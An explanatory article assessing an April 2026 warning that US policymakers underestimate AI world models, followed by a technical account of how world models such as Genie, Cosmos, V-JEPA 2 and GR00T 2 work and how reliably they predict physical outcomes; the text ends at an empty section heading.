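# The April 2026 warning that US policymakers underestimate world models

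## What did the researchers warn of in April 2026?

World models are artificial intelligence (AI) systems that predict how an environment will change, especially when a person or machine acts in it. Their developers hope to use them to guide robots and vehicles and to run simulations. On 22 April 2026, the US political news outlet Politico published a feature about them headlined "America Isn't Prepared For World Models". In the feature, Russell Wald, executive director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), said that many lawmakers do not know what a world model is. Blaine Fisher of Tulane University in New Orleans discussed the hardware the technology would need and its effect on daily life. The claims below are based on a summary of the feature published on 23 April by the technology news site The Decoder, *Researchers warn US politics is repeating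 its ChatGPT mistake with world models*.

The feature came out at a busy time for the field. In *ChatGPT and Claude?*, Olson (2026) counted three new world models in the preceding two weeks, one each from the US chipmaker Nvidia and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. She made a milder version of the same complaint, that attention to chatbots had made world models easy to overlook.

### Language models, world models and physical AI

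Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from a huge body of text to predict the next word. They write a letter or a computer program by predicting one word after another. Many newer systems also take in pictures and sound, though most still lose track of a scene as it changes.

A world model represents an environment and predicts how it will change, especially in response to an action. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them. AI world models learn from images, video, sensor recordings, and records of actions and their results.

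Physical AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. A world model can be one part of such a machine, alongside its cameras and motors. The Decoder uses "physical AI" more loosely to cover every application of world models, including molecular simulations for drug development that involve no robot.

Lifting a cup of coffee shows how the three differ. A language model can describe the movement correctly, but a robot performing it must work out where the handle is, whether the cup will slide or tip when a finger touches it, and what the coffee will do if the hand moves too fast. Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, used the example of a coffee mug in Fortune (2026) and called the task "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence". With a good world model, the robot could predict the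 result of several grips and choose one that keeps the coffee in the cup. Hebert, who has worked on robots for more than four decades, hopes world models will provide a faster and cheaper route to physical AI.

Specialists disagree on what the term "world model" covers. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, reports that Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded Stanford HAI, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said that it "is quickly becoming a buzzword"; he uses it to mean something that lets an AI system predict the consequences of its own actions. O'Brien adds that people tend to define a world model by what they hope to build with it, such as a robot or a video game.

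Fisher's own definition, in *World Models* (Fisher, 2025), an essay for Tulane's information technology department, is wider still. It includes any internal picture that lets a system keep track of a situation, predict how it might change and choose an action. That covers a robot dog crossing a living room, but also a tutoring program that predicts when a pupil will give up, or a financial planner that simulates a change of job. The last two don't need a motor or a supply chain, so the parts of the April warning that concern hardware and China apply only to world models of physical environments. Two experts might well have given a lawmaker different definitions of the term.

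### Six claims

The warning combines a forecast, some history, an impression of Congress and several statements about industry and law. Each can be right or wrong independently of the others. The table lists them as The Decoder reported them, with the kind of evidence relevant to each.

| Claim | Who makes it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| World models could matter as much as language models. | Researchers in general; LeCun sees them as a core building block of advanced AI | How well present systems predict, and whether robots work better with them |
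| Congress heard warnings about language models before ChatGPT and ignored them. | Wald, from memory | Testimony, reports and bills from before November 2022 |
| Many lawmakers do not know what a world model is. | Wald | A survey or, failing that, what Congress has done about robots |
| China is pulling ahead in robotics. | No single named speaker | Numbers, sales and abilities of Chinese and US robots |
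| After a breakthrough, the United States would have the "brain" but lack the supply chains for the hardware. | Wald; Fisher also stresses the need for hardware | Where robot parts come from, and how fast US firms could replace foreign suppliers |
| The harms need a different kind of governance. | Wald; Fisher on virtual worlds | Whether existing rules for vehicles, cameras, weapons and workplaces already cover them |

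The forecast about the importance of world models has no date, which makes it hard to refute. Some people in the field hold a stronger view. Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate on language models at Brown University to start a world-model company called Overworld, told O'Brien that fundamental research on language models was essentially over and that only applications remained. The April warning does not depend on that claim, because even if language models kept improving for years, a robot would still have to predict what happens when it pushes a cup.

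Wald bases the comparison with ChatGPT on a memory of warning Congress about language models before the chatbot's launch in November 2022, and of Congress taking no notice. That could mean that Congress passed no law, that it held no hearings, or only that the members in the room lost interest. The first two are much easier to check in the written record than the third.

The remark about lawmakers' ignorance is an impression too, though it comes from someone who has spent years teaching them. Stanford HAI's *Russell Wald* gives a softer version in its list of press coverage, summarising the Politico remarks as saying that many policymakers or officials "need to better understand the technologies and their implications". Few people would dispute that. The stronger claim, that many lawmakers could not say what a world model is, may well be true and still prove less than it seems to, because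 a senator can work on robot imports, self-driving cars or military drones without ever having heard the term.

A Chinese lead in robotics is not the same as a lead in world models. The Decoder's evidence is about hardware, a two-legged robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor that beat the human half-marathon record. In world models, Zhang and colleagues place both US and Chinese companies at the front, including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent.

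That split matters for the claim about the missing supply chain, which Wald likened to the trouble over 5G mobile networks. The claim depends on a breakthrough happening, and it assumes the "brain" would be American. If a Chinese company made the breakthrough first, the United States would be short of both the brain and the hardware. If nobody made it, manufacturers and the armed forces would still depend on foreign parts, but world models would have little to do with that problem. Fisher's point about cost holds in either case. Fisher told Politico that keeping up with the data demands of language models was already a struggle, and world models add the need for physical machines.

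Wald argues that world models need different governance because of risks to privacy, jobs and national security, with surveillance and autonomous weapons as the gravest examples. Fisher worries that people may retreat into virtual worlds with lifelike physics and AI companions, and that some will not want to leave their homes. A system that steers a forklift raises questions that rules written for chatbots don't cover, but existing rules for forklifts may already cover some of them. Wald and co-authors partly accept this in the Stanford brief, where they expect many uses to fall under existing regimes for autonomous vehicles, medical devices and industrial robots.

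### Who is speaking

Wald's expertise is in government. According to Stanford HAI, Wald has a degree in political science and global studies, managed national security and government affairs at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, and co-founded a Stanford "boot camp" that teaches members of Congress about new technology. Wald can therefore judge almost first-hand what lawmakers know, but depends on HAI's scientists to judge what world models will be able to do.

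Wald's career also gives him a stake in the diagnosis, because Stanford HAI teaches policymakers and so has an interest in finding that they need teaching. The institute has also campaigned for years for a National AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power and data for researchers. Wald co-wrote a report on building one in 2021, and the July 2026 brief proposes that it also supply shared robot data. The warning therefore supports remedies the institute already favoured, although that does not make Wald wrong about Congress.

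Google, whose AI laboratory Google DeepMind is one of the leading developers of world models, takes part in the institute's corporate membership scheme. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, endorses it in Stanford HAI's leaflet *HAI Founding Members Program*. One version of the leaflet prices founding membership at $5 million a year, of which $1,155,000 goes into a fund for research across Stanford that fits the member's AI priorities.

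Li, the institute's founding director, has the closest commercial tie, as co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, a start-up that sells world models. The brief by Zhang and colleagues, which Li co-wrote, discloses this in a footnote and adds that Li is on partial leave from Stanford. Its main text names World Labs among the companies leading the field. LeCun, whom The Decoder cites on the technology's importance, left Meta in 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris, which also works on world models. Two of the best-known scientists who call the technology the next big step therefore run companies that will prosper if they are right. A world-model company would gain from federal money for robots and shared data but could lose from strict safety rules, so the call for new governance is harder to attribute to commercial interest than the call for attention.

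Fisher has no comparable business interest on record, and less specialised knowledge. Tulane University's *Tulane Experts* lists Fisher under information technology, emergency management, AI and mapping from satellites and aircraft. Fisher's doctorate is in geography and anthropology, according to ExpertFile, and Fisher also trained as a paramedic. The December 2025 essay is a friendly, mostly hopeful introduction for general readers. In it, Fisher already feared that people would lose themselves in simulation, and imagined a "personal digital twin" that shows its owner a thousand variations of their life until the real one feels like "the disappointing branch". The essay does not mention China, Congress or supply chains. Fisher's April remark about hardware is common sense about robots, and is weaker evidence on industrial supply than a manufacturer's figures would be.

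US technology companies also stand to gain. The Decoder notes that they are pressing for a national robotics strategy that would also strengthen supply chains against China. A warning that China is ahead and that American hardware is missing helps that campaign, whatever its merits. The companies' account of what they need warrants the same caution as any other request for public support.

### Similar warnings by the summer

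Wald returned to the subject in a second Politico interview on 8 May 2026. In July a separate organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, took up much the same theme in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (2026). The July report says language models caught institutions "flat-footed" and urges them to engage earlier this time. It goes further than the April report on one point, crediting China with a "state-backed lead" in this next frontier of AI as a whole. Its case for the technology's importance relies on Li, LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who all lead companies that build world models, so its agreement with Wald is more independent on policy than on the technology's promise.

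Stanford HAI published its own brief, *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), on 27 July. It is a fuller statement of the April warning by some of the same people, with Wald as joint first author and Li among the other authors. The political scientist Amy Zegart, another co-author, was more hopeful in an interview about the brief than Wald had been in April. She said that with language models "we're playing catch-up", whereas researchers had spotted the problems of world models while the systems were only beginning to leave the laboratory.

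## How does a world model work?

### Predicting what an action will do

Most world models share one core. Given the state of an environment, s, and an action, a, the model predicts the next state, s′:

s′ = f(s, a)

The function f is usually a large neural network. Developers train it on recordings of many different actions and their results, adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) until its predictions come close to the recordings. For the robot reaching for a coffee mug, s includes the positions of the mug and the fingers, and a might be a push of five centimetres to the right. The output s′ is the scene after the push, perhaps with the mug at the edge of the table. Feeding s′ back into f with a second action gives a prediction two moves ahead. Repeating this extends the prediction further, until accumulated errors make it unreliable.

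Physical events are rarely certain, so many models give probabilities for several possible next states. A more awkward problem is that no robot sees the full state. The state of the mug includes its weight and how slippery it is, and a photograph shows neither. In World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), Fei-Fei Li explains this with a loop from textbooks on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. An agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, which it uses to choose its next action. In practice, most world models predict the next observation. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a robotics paper from Nvidia and Stanford, acknowledges this and uses the word "state" for what the cameras and joint sensors record.

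The same formula could describe a language model, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. But f would then be trivial, because it would only add the chosen word to the end of the text. The hard part is choosing the word. In a physical scene, f itself is hard, since the result of pushing an object depends on its weight, friction and whatever else is on the table. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference in terms of counterfactuals, saying that a world model should predict what would follow from an action, even one that never appeared in its training. Language models can answer some questions of that kind because their training text describes similar events.

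Kenneth Craik proposed the idea in 1943. In the 1960s, according to Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers gave machines internal models made of explicit rules, which worked only in very narrow settings. Researchers brought the idea to neural networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and reinforcement-learning agents began to practise inside models they had learned. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term "world model" and with the first such model trained on images. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that a more recent agent, Dreamer 4, learned from recordings alone to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It practised in its own predictions and did not play the game until it was tested. Meanwhile, companies had trained large video generators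 on millions of clips, which gave developers a much broader starting point than any one game.

### Generative world models

A generative world model predicts the next images of a scene. Nvidia's Cosmos family is a useful example because the company has published how an earlier member, Cosmos-Predict2, works.

Training starts with ordinary video. A single frame at 720p resolution has more than 900,000 pixels, so a separate network first compresses the clip by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width. It stores 16 numbers at each remaining position, compared with three colour values per pixel in the original. For a long clip, that leaves about one forty-eighth as many numbers.

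The next step is to spoil the compressed clip with random noise and train the main network to restore it. In symbols, with x for the clean clip, n for the noise and D for the network, training minimises the average of

‖ D(x + n) − x ‖²

which is the squared difference between the restored clip and the original. The network also receives a text description and one clean frame, the opening one. After enough practice it can start from that frame, with pure noise in place of the rest, and produce a plausible continuation. Engineers call this method diffusion.

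At this point the model is only a video generator, and nobody can intervene in the scene. To turn it into a world model, developers train it further on recordings that pair the images with actions, such as key presses or the positions of a robot's joints. The model learns to continue the same opening frame differently depending on the action. The finished model generates a frame or a short run of frames, takes in the next action, and uses that action and its own earlier output to generate what follows.

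Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates frames fast enough to feel like a game. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) describes how it makes 24 frames a second, each based on the earlier frames and the user's latest action. It draws on up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, so a user who turns around can expect to see the same wall. No game engine runs in the background. If the user bumps into a ball, it rolls because the network has predicted the pixels of a rolling ball.

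When a world model takes its own output as input, its mistakes carry over too. In *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, the developer O'Shei (2026) describes how small physical errors build up over successive frames until an intended grip turns into visual noise. To counter this, Nvidia trains the model on its own generated history as well as on real video, so that it learns to continue from slightly wrong frames.

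Google DeepMind announced the current version, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) write in *Genie 4* that the additions include sound, more natural human movement and steering by Google's Gemini models. The steering is the biggest change to the design. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that a Gemini model breaks a complicated request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it and revises the steps if the user changes something. Gangwar reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, but Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists about one minute of continuous interaction.

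Google DeepMind is also trying Genie 4 on robotics. In its example, a Gemini model plans a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as written captions, which serve as the "actions" while the simulation runs. The resulting video may show convincingly what a robot arm would look like doing the job, but the captions contain no joint angles or forces, so another system would have to turn the video into motor commands.

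Cosmos 3, the current generation of Nvidia's Cosmos, produces synthetic environments to replace costly data collection for robots and self-driving cars, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* (2026). In November, Nvidia (2026) added open models for interactive simulation. O'Shei counts four, each with 16 billion parameters. Two of them handle physics in opposite ways. Sim-Bimanual predicts video directly from a robot's control signals, 59 joint values at a time. Sim-Transfer uses a conventional physics program with hand-written rules to compute contact and depth, and uses its neural network only to turn the result into realistic camera images. O'Shei thinks Sim-Transfer is far more reliable for checking how a robot will behave.

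### Finding actions in video that has no labels

Almost all video on the internet has no record of actions. A video of someone playing a platform game shows the character jump but not the button press. Papernotes' *Genie* explains how the first version of Genie, published in 2024, got around this problem.

During training, one network takes the frames so far and the next frame, and summarises the change between them in a tiny code that can have only, say, eight values. A second network then has to rebuild the next frame using only the earlier frames and the code. The earlier frames already show the background, the character and the direction of travel, so the code doesn't need to include them. But they don't show whether the player is about to jump. Training pushes the two networks to use the code for that kind of information, and the eight values come to stand for moves like left, right,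 jump or nothing. Afterwards, a person can choose the value, and the second network draws the result.

The codes come without labels, so someone has to try them out to learn what they do. The method also suits games better than robots. Eight values can cover much of what a game controller does, but a two-armed robot with 59 joint readings has a far wider range of movements, and in unedited video a code could just as easily capture a camera movement as an action. *Game Worlds on Tap* noted at the time that Google did not disclose how it built Genie 2, the three-dimensional successor, so later versions may identify actions differently.

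### JEPA: predicting a description of the scene

A generative model has to produce every detail of a scene, including details that are unpredictable and that a robot doesn't need. JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, avoids this by predicting a compressed description of the scene. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), a Meta paper that LeCun co-authored, gives the example of a field, where it is possible and useful to predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of each blade of grass.

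V-JEPA 2 learns from video in four steps.

1. **Mask.** The program cuts a clip, y, into small blocks and removes some of them. The incomplete clip is x.
2. **Encode.** A network called the encoder, E, turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers that describe them.
3. **Predict.** A second network, the predictor P, receives these descriptions together with markers, m, for the places where blocks are missing. It predicts the descriptions of the missing blocks.
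4. **Compare.** A slowly changing copy of the encoder, Ē, describes the complete clip, and the program measures how far the predictions are from its descriptions of the missing blocks.

The quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

loss = ‖ P(m, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

The bars with a small 1 mean "add up the absolute differences". If P predicts 0.2 and 0.9 for a block where Ē outputs 0.5 and 0.7, that block adds 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 to the loss.

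The letters sg stand for "stop gradient", an instruction to adjust E and P but not Ē. Ē's parameters are instead a running average of E's. Without an arrangement like this, the encoder could learn to describe every clip with the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. Generative models don't have this problem because their target is the video itself, which training cannot change.

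Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video plus a million still images. They estimate that using long, high-resolution clips throughout training would have taken a single graphics processor about 60 years. Starting with shorter, lower-resolution clips made training more than eight times faster.

After the first stage of training, the model could fill gaps in a video but had learned nothing about actions. The second stage was much smaller. It used under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public collection in which people control a robot arm from a distance. Each frame comes with seven numbers: three for the position of the gripper, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The change in those numbers from one frame to the next serves as the action. The paper calls the recordings "unlabeled" because they do not include the task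 or whether the arm succeeded. They are still action-labelled data, which is scarce, but the model needed very little of it.

In this stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters. The predictor takes the description of the current frame, the position of the arm and an action, and predicts the description of the next frame. This is the same function, s′ = f(s, a), with descriptions in place of states. In part of the training, the predictor also predicts a second step from its own output, for the same reason that Nvidia trains Cosmos on generated frames.

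### How V-JEPA 2 chooses a move

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the result they want. The encoder turns it into a description, g. The planner then tries out sequences of actions in the model, without moving the arm, and scores each sequence by the distance between its predicted end state and the goal:

distance = ‖ predicted description − g ‖₁

To find the best sequence of actions, the program starts with random candidates. It keeps those that end nearest the goal, draws new candidates similar to them, and repeats this several times. The arm then carries out only the first action of the best sequence. The camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again from there.

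Real descriptions use about 360,000 numbers per frame, but this invented example uses only two. They give the position of a gripper, seen from above, as its distance to the right and forward in centimetres. The gripper starts at (0, 0) and its goal is (12, 6), with a small box in the way.

| Candidate move | Predicted end position | Distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 right and 6 forward, straight at the goal | (4, 2), stopped by the box | 8 + 4 = 12 |
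| 10 right, past the box | (10, 0) | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| 5 forward | (0, 5) | 12 + 1 = 13 |

The planner picks the move to the right only because the model predicts that the gripper would hit the box on the straight line. Using simple arithmetic alone, it would have picked the straight line. If the gripper actually stops at (9, 0), a centimetre short, the planner starts its next round from (9, 0) and corrects for the error.

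With this method, the robot can get stuck when it has to move away from the goal before approaching it, such as when it must first fetch an object. For tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it elsewhere, the Meta team broke the task into parts for the robot by giving it two intermediate photographs, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object close to its destination.

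The team tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, using one ordinary camera and no further training. In three tests of reaching for a point in space, the gripper ended within four centimetres of the goal. The arms could also grasp and move unfamiliar objects, though not every time. The researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements, and with an early version of Cosmos adapted to the same arm. All three usually managed to reach the goal, but their results differed when they had to handle objects.

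Assran and colleagues suggest that video generators had seen little use for planning because generating a video for each candidate sequence of actions takes so much computation. A JEPA avoids this step, but its predictions are lists of numbers that nobody can watch, whereas an engineer can look at a generated clip and notice a mug passing through a table. A JEPA also can't by itself provide a virtual world for people to explore. Nvidia has since shown that a video generator can plan too, so which design is better remains an open question.

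### Renderers, simulators and planners

Li sorts world models by what they produce rather than by how they work inside. A renderer produces images for people to look at. A simulator produces a state, meaning the shapes, materials and motion that other programs can use in calculations. A planner produces actions. All three are parts of the loop of action, state and observation, and the essay presents them as different outputs of the same underlying knowledge. Someone who understands how a cup sits on a table can picture it from behind, predict what a push would do and reach out to pick it up.

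| Function | Example | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Google DeepMind's Genie 4 | The most mature, with products on sale |
| Simulator | World Labs' Marble | Early for models learned from data; conventional simulation is well established |
| Planner | Nvidia's GR00T 2 | The least mature, with companies testing it in factories |

Marble turns text, images, video or a rough spatial sketch into a three-dimensional scene that a user can explore. It produces one version of the scene as "Gaussian splats", a cloud of soft coloured blobs that looks realistic from any angle. It also produces a "collision mesh", a plain surface that a physics program can use to work out what touches what. A simulated robot can therefore bump into Marble's walls, which it couldn't do with walls in a video. Li places Marble between renderer and simulator, but the July brief by Zhang and colleagues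 lists it as a renderer, next to Tencent's HY-World 2.0, which also makes explorable scenes from text or pictures. Because Li's own co-authors classify Marble differently, the categories are probably better for explaining systems than for writing rules about them. The brief makes a similar point, and recommends tying safeguards to how people use a system.

Li considers the simulator the most important of the three, because images and the consequences of actions can both be derived from an accurate state. This argument also benefits World Labs, whose Marble is moving toward simulation. It may still be right, but V-JEPA 2 plans without explicit geometry. The July brief acknowledges that explicit simulation is not the only approach, since some recent models learn images, motion and control together.

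Li said in June that almost all the impressive demonstrations of planners in the previous two years had taken place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few objects and short tasks, and that none had proved itself at the length and variety that real work demands. By November, a few planners were moving beyond the laboratory. In *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Docca (2026) reports that the manufacturer Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server assembly, Siemens is evaluating it for industrial use, and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. None of these projects is yet evidence of reliable everyday operation.

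### Prediction and control in one network

GR00T 2 belongs to a new class that Nvidia calls "world action models", which use a single network to predict what will happen and choose what to do. *Cosmos Policy* describes an early example in detail. Its designers started with Cosmos-Predict2, the video generator with two billion parameters, and left its structure unchanged. They encoded everything else the robot needs as extra frames of video.

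For a robot with three cameras, the sequence has eleven frames. The first is blank for technical reasons. The next four hold the robot's current position and its three camera images, and the sixth holds its next movements. The last five hold the predicted position, three predicted images and a score for how likely the task is to succeed. A movement is only a short list of numbers, so the program repeats the list until it fills a frame. The network then replaces noise with plausible content, as it always did.

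The model's output depends on which frames it receives clean and which it has to fill in. If it receives only the present, it chooses an action. If it receives the present and an action, it predicts the future, which makes it a world model in the strict sense of s′ = f(s, a). If it also receives the future, it estimates the score. Training uses half of the examples for choosing actions and a quarter for each of the other two tasks.

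The robot can act on the network's first choice without using the images it predicts. It can also plan, which means proposing several actions, predicting the result of each, and carrying out the one with the highest predicted score. In two difficult tasks with real robots, planning raised the completion rate by 12.5 per cent on average. Before the robot could plan this way, the designers had to let it try tasks on its own and record how they ended. Human demonstrations nearly always succeed, so a model trained on them alone learns little about failure and can't steer the robot away from it.

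GR00T 2 applies the same general idea on a larger scale. Nvidia built it on Cosmos and trained it on data from robots and people, including 100,000 hours of first-person video. According to Docca, it completed 40 of 50 test tasks at least once without any demonstration of the task. This is a lenient measure because it doesn't show how often attempts failed, which a factory operator would want to know.

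### Language or video as the starting point?

The main alternatives to these systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build them by taking a model trained on captioned pictures and training it further to produce robot movements. The disagreement is over which kind of initial training helps a robot more.

Language gives a robot general knowledge that it won't learn from watching objects move, such as which things a toddler might choke on. *Cosmos Policy*, which favours video, acknowledges that vision-language-action models (VLAs) cope well with concepts that never appeared in their robot training. The argument for video is that millions of clips contain a great deal of information about how things move, fall and collide, whereas a captioned photograph shows what a mug looks like but not how it tips.

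Published comparisons currently favour video models. *Cosmos Policy* averaged 93.6 per cent on real tasks for a two-armed robot, ahead of leading VLAs trained on the same demonstrations. Dreamer 4 beat agents based on vision-language models in Minecraft. In both cases, the winner's developers ran the comparison. Training each system on demonstrations of the tasks also tests movement more than general knowledge, where a VLA should have the advantage. Nvidia's own choices may be stronger evidence. An earlier model from its GR00T line was among the VLAs that *Cosmos Policy* outperformed, and the company has now built GR00T 2 on a video model. Even so, Docca claims only a top-three place for GR00T 2 across four benchmarks that include both kinds of model, with first place on some of them, so the two kinds look close in performance.

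Developers are also starting to combine world models with language models. Other AI agents can use GR00T 2 to carry out skills in sequence and recover from errors, much as Gemini directs events in Genie 4. In such a system, the language model sets the goal, such as putting a mug in the dishwasher, and the world model plans the movements needed to pick it up. A breakthrough in world models would then make language models more valuable, and companies that already have both, such as Google, would be well placed to benefit.

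### The companies and their money

Zhang and colleagues name three newer companies among the leaders, alongside the large technology companies: World Labs, LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) and Odyssey. They describe funding for the field as growing but give no total. According to a February 2026 report they cite, the design-software company Autodesk invested $200 million in World Labs. Autodesk's customers are architects, engineers and film-makers, who can use good three-dimensional scenes even if robots never learn to plan in them.

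Jack Parker-Holder, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on Genie, expects a few large companies to dominate after a period of consolidation. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, his team compares world models today to language models in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

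## How reliable are world models now?

The April warning depends on a forecast that world models could matter as much as language models. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but researchers can check how well current systems predict and whether the predictions help robots. The results from 2026 are mixed. World models can already help engineers choose among robot control programs, at least for tabletop tasks. They are much worse at predicting how and when a robot will fail, and some generate nearly the same video whether a car pulls away gently or at full power.

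### Why errors build up

To look far ahead, a world model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Suppose each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent. The chance that 100 steps in a row are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. After 300 steps it falls below 5 per cent. At 24 frames a second, 100 frames make up only about four seconds of video. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9 per cent would lift the chance over 100 steps to about 90 per cent, so small gains per step matter a great deal.

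In practice, errors are not independent, because one error makes others more likely. Once a cup has sunk slightly into the table, for example, the model has to continue from a scene unlike any in its training. But many errors are harmless, such as a tablecloth of the wrong shade, and a robot can correct its course by looking again. A robot using V-JEPA 2 carries out one action and then takes a new picture, so it never relies on 100 predictions in a row. This correction isn't available when engineers test a control program in a world model instead of on a real robot. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* names compounding errors over long runs and slow speed as main obstacles to such testing.

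### Predicting when a robot will fail

A policy is the program that turns a robot's camera images into movements. Testing a policy on a real robot is slow because someone has to supervise the machine and put the objects back after every attempt. A world model can stand in for the robot and its surroundings. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the image that would follow, and the policy responds to that image. This cycle repeats until the task succeeds or fails.

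*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven world models at this job. Its main test used five policies and 20 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts per policy and task. It compared each world model with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, using the same starting scenes. Because attempts vary by chance, it also compared two runs of the simulator with each other. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

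| What they compared | Simulator and its own rerun | Best of the seven world models |
|---|---|---|
| How often each policy succeeds (correlation) | 0.942 | 0.597 |
| The stage at which each policy fails (correlation) | 0.903 | 0.095 |
| Which of two object positions is harder | 100% | 68.5% |
| Which of two object angles is harder | 95% | 59.0% |
| Which of two object sizes is harder | 100% | 75.8% |

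The second-best model reached a correlation of only 0.260 on success rates, and two models had negative correlations.

In the simulator, a policy for handling a bottle succeeded every time with the bottle at one angle and failed every time with it turned another 20 degrees. Four of the world models predicted that the turn would help, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. In another task, sorting blocks by size, two-thirds of one policy's attempts failed as the robot gripped the smallest block. A world model called DreamDojo predicted 6 per cent, and predicted that most failures would happen while the robot was placing the blocks. An engineer relying on that prediction would have tried to fix the wrong part of the policy.

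Across all such scene changes, 95.2 per cent of the world models' predictions understated the effect on success. This is less damning than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately chose changes with large effects, and no prediction can exaggerate a fall from 100 per cent to zero. But that choice does not explain why the models so often got the direction wrong. A bigger caveat is that the researchers checked these predictions only against a simulator. They also ran two tasks on a real humanoid robot, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes, but did not test the effects of scene changes on it.

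### Looking right and being right

Wrong predictions do more harm when they look right. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether video models respond to a change in a physical detail. They wrote 319 pairs of instructions, with both instructions in a pair applied to the same real photograph of a road or a robot arm. In one pair, a car either creeps forward or accelerates as hard as it can. A good model should show the car ending up in clearly different places in the two videos.

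An AI judge checked whether the actions in each pair differed as instructed, whether the motion obeyed physics, whether the background stayed the same, and whether the endings differed in the right way. Its verdicts matched those of human graders on 82 per cent of decisions, nearly as often as the humans agreed with one another. The best of nine models, Grok Imagine, averaged 51.7 per cent over the four checks and got the ending right in 45.1 per cent of pairs. The four models with openly available weights averaged about 28 per cent overall.

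The models did best when the change was easy to see. They produced the right difference in 40.4 per cent of pairs that varied force or speed, 14.2 per cent of those that varied a surface's slipperiness, and 7.4 per cent of those that varied an object's mass. A photograph doesn't show mass or slipperiness, so a model has to take them from the instruction and work out their effects.

Judging videos one at a time can hide this weakness. HunyuanVideo passed the physics check on 64.4 per cent of single videos but only 12.2 per cent of pairs. But most bad pairs also contained a fault that a careful viewer could have spotted in a single video. Where both videos passed every individual check, the ending was wrong in only 8.3 per cent of cases. The models were general video generators that followed written instructions and had no extra training for the test. A model trained on a robot's joint movements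 might respond to them more reliably.

An earlier test, Physics-IQ, compared generated video with real events. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. A model received either the first three seconds of video or only the last frame of that clip, and had to predict the next five seconds. A score of 100 would mean that its prediction matched the first real take as closely as the second take did.

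The best of eight models scored 29.5 on physics. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos, and an AI judge could tell them from real ones only 55.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. But Sora came last on physics with a score of 10, though it lost some points for cutting to new camera angles, which is a fault but not a physics error. In a video from another model, each frame looks fine by itself, but when a burning match touches a glass of water, a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire. The study found no significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

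*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) later found unclear instructions in about a third of the test items and stray movements in many of the reference videos. With these corrected, six newer models scored between 25 and 35. On the original scale, the best result for a model working from a single frame rose from 22.8 in January 2025 to 35.4 in the 2026 tests. That is slow progress for a period in which generated video came to look far better. The scoring is strict, since a model loses points for a plausible sequence of events that differs from the one on film.

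Models built for driving and robotics had similar problems. *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (2025) scored six scene generators on visual quality, consistency over time, how well they followed instructions, physics and, for the driving models, traffic rules. None averaged above 2.7 out of 4. The faults included traffic lights floating in the air and a car appearing suddenly from behind a truck. The systems date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI models did the scoring, so the scores are more useful as a baseline than as a description of world models in late 2026.

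### A limit that more data will not remove

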